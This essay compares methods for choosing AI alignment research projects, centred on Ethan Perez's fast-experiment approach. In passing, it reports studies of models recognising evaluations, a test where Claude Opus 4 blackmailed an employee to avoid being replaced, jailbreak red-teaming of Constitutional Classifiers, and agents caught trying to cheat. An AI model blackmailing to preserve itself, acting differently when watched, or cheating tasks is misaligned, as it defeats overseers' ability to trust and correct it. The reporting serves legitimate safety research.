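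A long list of projects supports Perez's belief that the field needs more people to carry out existing ideas. It isn't evidence against Wentworth's view, since he would also expect well-defined projects to be plentiful where research is easy. Karnofsky's real answer is that fairly simple measures may be enough to get useful work out of AI systems at roughly human level, and that a few months of such work could amount to millions of person-years of research, including research on how to align more powerful systems. Wentworth lists a similar hope among the excuses people give for avoiding hard problems. If Karnofsky is right, a modest safeguard for today's models can be very valuable because it gives researchers more time and AI help, but otherwise it may work perfectly without reducing the main danger.

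### Situational awareness and robustness since 2024

Two research directions from the interview are now old enough to test the objection. Perez came to situational awareness bottom-up, and its importance has since become clear. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could distinguish tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real case, so guessing would score 0.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92.

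*Agentic Misalignment*, a study that Perez posted in June 2025, placed models in invented companies where they could blackmail an employee to avoid being replaced. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the employee in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it said it was in a test. This doesn't prove that the belief caused the difference, because the researchers didn't assign the beliefs. But it is a good reason to distrust a reassuring result from a model that has recognised the test.

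So Perez's borrowed sense of what mattered served him well here. It is more doubtful that his own early experiments made much difference, because other people were already working on the topic. They included his interviewer, Balesni, who co-wrote a September 2023 paper on measuring situational awareness and the *Situational Awareness Dataset*, a benchmark of more than 13,000 questions that appeared in July 2024. In the model above, *b* was high, but *q* was close to one and *d* was probably a few months at most. If the commenter meant that this direction was unimportant, they were wrong, but they were probably right that the work would have happened anyway.

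Adversarial robustness is a better case for Perez, who chose the topic top-down and let experiments decide the technique. The main result was *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of content a model may and may not provide. A language model then used the list to generate many harmless and harmful conversations, which the team varied by translating them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They trained two classifiers on these conversations. One checks what the user sends, and the other checks the model's answer as the model writes it and can stop a harmful answer partway through.

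The team invited people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would extract detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. None of the 183 participants found one in an estimated 3,000 hours. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests, so the team built a more practical version and tested it with 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts. The share that succeeded fell from 86% for the unprotected model to 4.4%. Refusals of ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took 23.7% more computing power. In a public test of this version in February 2025, four of 339 participants passed all eight levels, and one of them used a universal jailbreak.

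Anthropic deployed classifiers of this kind with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, as part of stricter safeguards against people using its models to make weapons. A successor described in January 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, runs a lightweight first check on all conversations and sends only suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more compute. It also reads the model's internal activity. It used a fortieth as much compute as the team's own baseline and refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Two of the three techniques Perez was considering in early 2024, a separate monitor and the use of model internals, ended up in the same system.

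Others would probably have built a similar defence eventually. Meta had released Llama Guard, a model that classifies both users' messages and a chatbot's answers, in December 2023, so the general idea was available. Anthropic's policy also required better protection before the company released more dangerous models, so someone there would have had to work on the problem. Perez and his colleagues probably sped up the development of a defence that held up under unusually heavy attack and was cheap enough to use. Even a six-month delay could have mattered, since Anthropic would have had to postpone a model or release it with weaker protection. Wentworth could accept all this and still object that blocking dangerous requests from people does little to control a highly capable system with goals of its own.

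Neither case can establish how often Perez's method succeeds, because he chose the examples himself and an interview favours projects that produced results. Estimating a success rate would require a record of every idea he tested, including those he dropped after an afternoon, and a comparable record from researchers who choose differently. The two cases do suggest that his bottom-up habit is better at finding important topics than neglected ones, as one would expect when the topics come from other people's conversations.

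### Has AI moved the bottleneck?

Perez's reply to the commenter depended on a shortage of people to carry out ideas. AI systems can now supply some of that labour. In July 2025, Karnofsky's list already included training them to work as alignment researchers, and in Anthropic's 2026 experiment Claude tried a new way of correcting a model's misbehaviour about every 70 minutes. But Anthropic had set the goal, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether AI systems can identify important problems themselves.

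This kind of automation weakens Perez's 2024 case for quick execution. When hardly anyone had time to run an obvious experiment, a fast researcher could bring its result forward by months or years. If an agent can run it this week, *d* in the formula shrinks to almost nothing, and the commenter's objection to easy projects becomes stronger. Execution in a broader sense may still be scarce, because someone has to check what the agents report, and a monitor caught some of Anthropic's agents trying to cheat. Karnofsky's hope of handing alignment research to AI systems depends on the same ability to check their work, so a project that improved such checking would be harder to dismiss as work chosen only because it is easy.

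## How does the method differ from other advice on choosing research problems?

Several other researchers have explained how they choose projects, and most consider a project's importance earlier in the process than Perez does. The best-known account is "You and Your Research", a 1986 talk by the mathematician Richard Hamming, given after a career at Bell Labs. *An Opinionated Guide to ML Research* (Schulman, 2020) recommends the talk and discusses similar topics for machine learning. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, first wrote the guide in 2017 for new researchers there.

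*Research as a stochastic decision process* (Steinhardt, 2018) focuses on the order in which to tackle the parts of an uncertain project. *11 heuristics for choosing (alignment) research projects* (Orpheus16 and danesherbs, 2023) lists the questions that Dane Sherburn uses to compare projects. Sherburn had trained at SERI MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors.

| | Where to start | When to show importance | How soon to get feedback | When to stop |
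|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perez | A problem or a promising result | Often after the first tests | Within a day | When a better project is available |
| Hamming | An important problem with a possible way in | Before starting | No set limit | When a way into a more important problem appears |
| Schulman | A specific goal | Before starting | No set limit | Less often than most people do |
| Steinhardt | The part that will reveal failure fastest | Left open | As early as possible | When there is a reason the whole approach can't work |
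| Sherburn | A believable story of impact | Before starting | Within a day or a week | When the project isn't working or something better appears |

### Where to start

Hamming used to ask colleagues at lunch what the important problems in their field were, and then why they weren't working on them. He called a problem important only if there was a way to attack it, however valuable a solution would be, so he thought physicists were right to leave time travel and antigravity alone. He thought great scientists keep 10 to 20 important problems in mind and drop their other work when a new idea suggests a way to attack one. A promising result can therefore determine what Hamming works on next, as it can for Perez, but Hamming lists his problems beforehand.

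Three junior researchers whom John Wentworth mentored at SERI MATS in 2022 took the search for importance further by first looking for the single most important problem in alignment. *How (not) to choose a research project* (Garrett, Chu and Johannes, 2022) describes how they drew a tree of everything that makes alignment hard, with the obstacles to solving each problem branching out below it, and looked for obstacles that kept recurring. But they couldn't tell which problem mattered most without doing some research first, and they struggled to come up with projects. They now recommend choosing a set of very important problems and looking for a clever way to make progress on any of them, which is close to what Hamming does.

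Schulman divides research into two kinds that resemble Perez's two modes. In idea-driven work, a researcher reads a paper and thinks of a way to improve on it. In goal-driven work, the researcher picks a specific new ability for AI systems and solves whatever problems stand in the way. Schulman recommends goal-driven work to most people, mainly because researchers everywhere read the same papers, have similar ideas and duplicate each other's work.

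Schulman's example comes from his PhD, when he wanted a simulated humanoid robot to learn to run from scratch. After DeepMind used a method called Q-learning to play Atari games, many researchers rushed to improve it. Schulman had already decided that Q-learning didn't suit his robot, so he kept working on a different family of methods and later developed PPO, now one of his best-known algorithms. In his earlier work, by contrast, his supervisor had chosen the goal of getting robots to handle things like rope and cloth, and the most influential result came from a subproblem that Schulman hadn't expected.

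Schulman's warning about duplication applies to Perez's work on situational awareness, but less to experiments with a newly released model, because few people have had time to run them.

### When to show that a project matters

Sherburn first asks whether he can tell a believable story in which the project reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe. He suggests estimating the reduction with a rough numerical model. He then asks whether any result would change his mind, because an experiment on an important topic can still be a waste of time if he already knows the answer. Perez often leaves such questions until he writes his proposal.

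Redwood Research's first project shows that a good rationale isn't enough. In an October 2021 question-and-answer session, Redwood said it was looking for project ideas with a compelling link to the problem of aligning systems far more capable than people. It also wanted to know whether a technique would remain useful for such systems or was a dead end. At the time, its researchers were training a language model never to continue a story with someone getting injured. They argued that this problem resembled part of the larger one, and that solving it would provide a baseline that later researchers would need for judging more advanced methods. They also listed ways that Redwood might fail, and thought there was a big risk of completing projects that turned out to be useless.

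Buck Shlegeris, who helped found Redwood, and Ryan Greenblatt, an early researcher there, discussed the project in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* in January 2026. A major conference had accepted the paper, but Shlegeris said it had little impact. When he asked Perez whether it had helped with Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's later, rather similar defence against jailbreaks, Perez said it hadn't been very influential. Shlegeris thinks the main difference was that Redwood used an artificial definition of failure and wasn't yet thinking of language models as systems that answer people's questions. The story of impact had led Redwood to a problem that mattered, years before Anthropic's paper, but the researchers couldn't tell from it which version of the problem to work on.

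Redwood's next choice, moving some of its staff to interpretability in late 2021, went wrong for other reasons. The field looked promising, and Shlegeris thought it suited his strength in mathematics. He now regards this as a poor reason, because inventing mathematical concepts wasn't the skill the work most needed. He also thinks the team asked for too much back-chaining from individual projects. He says they should have behaved like biologists with the first microscope and run the simplest untried experiments before moving on to harder ones.

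That seems to support Perez's bottom-up mode, but Shlegeris and Greenblatt also think Redwood probably shouldn't have worked on interpretability at all. Shlegeris believes they would have chosen different work if they had thought more about how AI would develop and what a realistic safety plan would require. If he is right about both mistakes, Redwood needed more top-down reasoning to choose the field and less to choose experiments within it. Perez's robustness work followed this pattern.

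Redwood now looks for work that seems fairly easy but might not get done otherwise. Greenblatt worries that Redwood has overcorrected and now tries too few ambitious projects. He argues that if a few projects account for most of the value of research, some people should attempt things that would obviously matter a great deal if they worked.

Other people's judgements of importance can mislead too. Wentworth told Garrett, Chu and Johannes that their first idea, a general method for finding precise definitions of intuitive concepts, was the best he had heard yet. They later decided it was silly, and they explain in a footnote that it was among the first projects he had looked at and that the others were even worse. They dropped their second idea, a new version of information theory, after the alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asked for a concrete example of how it would help solve alignment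 and they didn't have one. Perez also relies on reviewers, and in this case Yudkowsky's specific question was much more useful than Wentworth's general praise.

### How soon to get feedback

Steinhardt gives a mathematical argument for testing some parts of a project before others. Suppose that every part has to succeed for the project to succeed. If a part takes time *t* and has a probability *p* of succeeding, and the chance of discovering a failure is the same in every minute of work, then failures appear at the rate

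λ = ln(1/*p*) / *t*

This follows because *p*, the probability of finishing the task without a failure, equals *e*^(−λ*t*). A researcher should start with the part that has the highest λ, since that exposes a doomed project before anyone has spent time on the other parts.

In one of Steinhardt's examples, an easy task takes 30 minutes and succeeds 90% of the time, while a hard task takes four hours and succeeds 40% of the time. Their failure rates are about 0.0035 and 0.0038 per minute, so the hard task should narrowly come first. But if failures only appear at the end of a task, the easy task should come first. Starting with it saves an average of 24 minutes (a 10% chance of avoiding four hours' work), while starting with the hard one saves 18 minutes (a 60% chance of avoiding half an hour's work). Steinhardt admits that both assumptions about when failures appear are somewhat wrong in practice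 and that people can't estimate these probabilities precisely.

He gets a larger gain by looking for a quick way to learn whether each part is feasible before completing any of them. This is the same idea as Perez's derisking experiments. For instance, someone who needs a large dataset can download a few thousand examples and read some of them before preparing the rest.

Miranda (2026) gives similar advice in a Stanford course, telling students to find the biggest uncertainty in their project and reduce it first. The course calls this "vectoring" and uses "velocity" for the speed at which students then reduce the risk. Unlike Steinhardt's rule, vectoring puts the biggest uncertainty first even if resolving it would take months and resolving a smaller one would take an hour.

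A quick experiment can show whether a method works without showing whether the problem was worth solving. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, names moving fast as one of the most important research habits in *My Research Process* (2025), alongside setting priorities and doubting one's own results. But elsewhere in the same series, he says that feedback on a choice of problem can take months or years, so he expects people to learn to design experiments much sooner than they learn to choose projects. He suggests that beginners predict what their mentor will say about a decision and investigate when the prediction is wrong. Perez's one-day loop therefore gives a junior researcher plenty of practice at running experiments but little at judging which problems matter, which is another reason for Perez's advice to get direction from someone senior.

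Shlegeris draws a related lesson from Redwood's first project, which took up nearly all of its technical staff for six months. He wishes Redwood had assumed its first attempt would be bad and chosen something it could finish in a month. The staff would then have gone through the whole process, including publication, before committing to anything large, an experience Perez's daily results wouldn't have given them.

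### When to stop

The clearest disagreement with Perez is about leaving a project for a better one. Schulman thinks researchers more often fail by switching too much than by switching too little. While they struggle to get one idea to work, they see another promising one and want to switch to it. A single wrong detail can also make a sound idea look hopeless. Schulman advises people to look back over several months and check that most of their time went into projects that produced something, such as a paper or blog post. Many small dead ends are fine, but leaving many projects half-finished for newer ideas is a bad sign.

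Perez's advice to spend a week testing the alternative partly addresses this concern. Schulman says people should try a new idea if it is quick to test and could matter a lot. But he expects the first results to disappoint in most cases, so people would often return to their original project after a week's test. The two men disagree more when the new idea does well in its first week. Perez would probably switch, but Schulman would still worry about how many projects the researcher had left unfinished.

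Steinhardt has a stricter standard for giving up on an idea. He says that when an experiment fails, the researcher may have tried only a tiny fraction of the ways to carry out the idea, so the failure alone is little evidence about the rest. Pessimism isn't enough either, though it is a good reason to look for an argument that the idea can't work. Steinhardt once spent months on several approaches before realising that they all failed for the same reason, which he could have worked out from the first couple of weeks' results. He now rules out ideas so quickly that he usually runs short of ideas rather than time to test them. Perez has the opposite impression of alignment research as a whole, but the two views are compatible because a fast researcher can run out of ideas even when the field has plenty.

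Redwood stopped most of its interpretability work because its results counted against the whole approach, not just one attempt at it, and Steinhardt would probably accept that reason. Its researchers developed causal scrubbing, a way to measure how well an explanation accounts for what a model does, and applied it to existing explanations, but the scores were unimpressive. Meanwhile, Greenblatt had studied how very small models choose between "is" and "was", and found many overlapping rules of thumb with no simple summary. These results came in late 2022, about a year after Redwood had entered the field.

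### One project under four sets of rules

Suppose a researcher in early 2024 wants to test whether a model can tell an evaluation from real use. The researcher plans to show it 100 conversations, half from tests and half from ordinary users, and ask which are which.

Perez would paste a few examples into a chat window that afternoon. If the answers looked interesting, he would spend the rest of the day on a larger test, then write up the results and ask colleagues whether to continue the project.

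Sherburn would begin with the story of impact. A company might release a dangerous model because it recognised the company's tests and behaved well only during them, and this project could show which tests to distrust. He would then ask whether he already knew the answer. If he was almost sure that the model would do better than chance, he would need a more informative question, such as which clues it relied on. His list also includes possible harms, which Schulman and Steinhardt don't discuss. A large collection of labelled tests could help someone train a model to recognise tests.

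Schulman would want a more specific goal than "work on situational awareness". He might aim to build the first safety test that no current model can distinguish from real use. The 100 conversations would then be a useful first step. If the researcher only wanted to score slightly better than the last paper, Schulman would tell them to find something with a larger possible benefit.

Steinhardt would list everything that has to be true for the project to work: the researcher can get real conversations, the model recognises tests by more than their formatting, and recognising a test changes its behaviour. Steinhardt often starts with a prototype that cheats on a difficult part. Here, the researcher could tell the model that it is being tested and see whether it behaves differently. If it doesn't, its ability to recognise tests on its own may matter less. This wouldn't settle the question, because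 the model may not believe what it is told, but it would give some evidence of whether that ability matters within an hour.

All four would accept a quick test on an existing model, but they disagree about whether to consider importance first. Steinhardt's formula helps show why. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first experiment takes four hours and has a 60% chance of success, while an hour's conversation with an expert has a 30% chance of revealing that the project doesn't matter. The formula gives a rate of about 0.13 per hour for the experiment and 0.36 for the conversation, so the conversation should come first, as Sherburn would prefer.

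In Perez's experience, however, people give vague answers about situational awareness until they see a specific idea. If the expert could recognise only a quarter of the unimportant projects from a vague description, the rate for the conversation would fall to about 0.08 per hour, and the experiment should come first. If the experiment took ten minutes instead of four hours, it should come first in both cases. Perez's order therefore makes most sense for very quick tests of ideas that are hard to judge in the abstract, while Sherburn's is much safer for a project with a month of preparation.

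The rules could also lead to different decisions. If the model does no better than chance on the first afternoon, Perez could drop the idea, having lost little time, and try again with the next model. Steinhardt would want to know why it had failed, and Schulman might continue if the goal was important enough.

Suppose the test works but two other teams are building something similar. Perez would talk to them and probably carry on. Schulman would look for a goal that set the project apart. Sherburn's 11 questions don't cover duplication, so they give no reason to stop. Under Redwood's present approach, the researcher would probably leave the project to the other teams, because the work would get done anyway.

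### How well tested is the advice?

All of this advice rests mainly on experience, and none of these researchers reports a controlled test of it. Steinhardt comes closest to measuring a benefit. He says he made little progress for more than a year before he adopted his approach, then completed a project every four months on average. But he made other changes at the same time, and he is only one person. The mathematics shows which order is best if his assumptions hold, but not that researchers who guess at the probabilities will get more done.

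Hamming and Schulman draw on successful careers, their own and their colleagues', without counting the people who followed the same rules and achieved little. Garrett, Chu and Johannes wrote after only three weeks, before they could know whether their third project would succeed. Shlegeris and Greenblatt are unusually open about their failures, but they can't know how the projects they now wish they had chosen would have turned out. Greenblatt doubts that reading the right blog post would have prevented Redwood's mistakes in interpretability. He blames those mistakes more on poor instincts about how to prioritise the work and when to give up than on a poor sense of which ideas were exciting.

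One reader of Nanda's series tried some of its advice on an AI coding agent. He added research principles, taken mainly from one of the posts, to the agent's instructions and asked it to run a variation on a published experiment. The agent had failed with his earlier, simpler instructions, but it succeeded with the new ones and took fewer steps. However, he had chosen the experiment himself and had kept adjusting the instructions until the agent could do this task.
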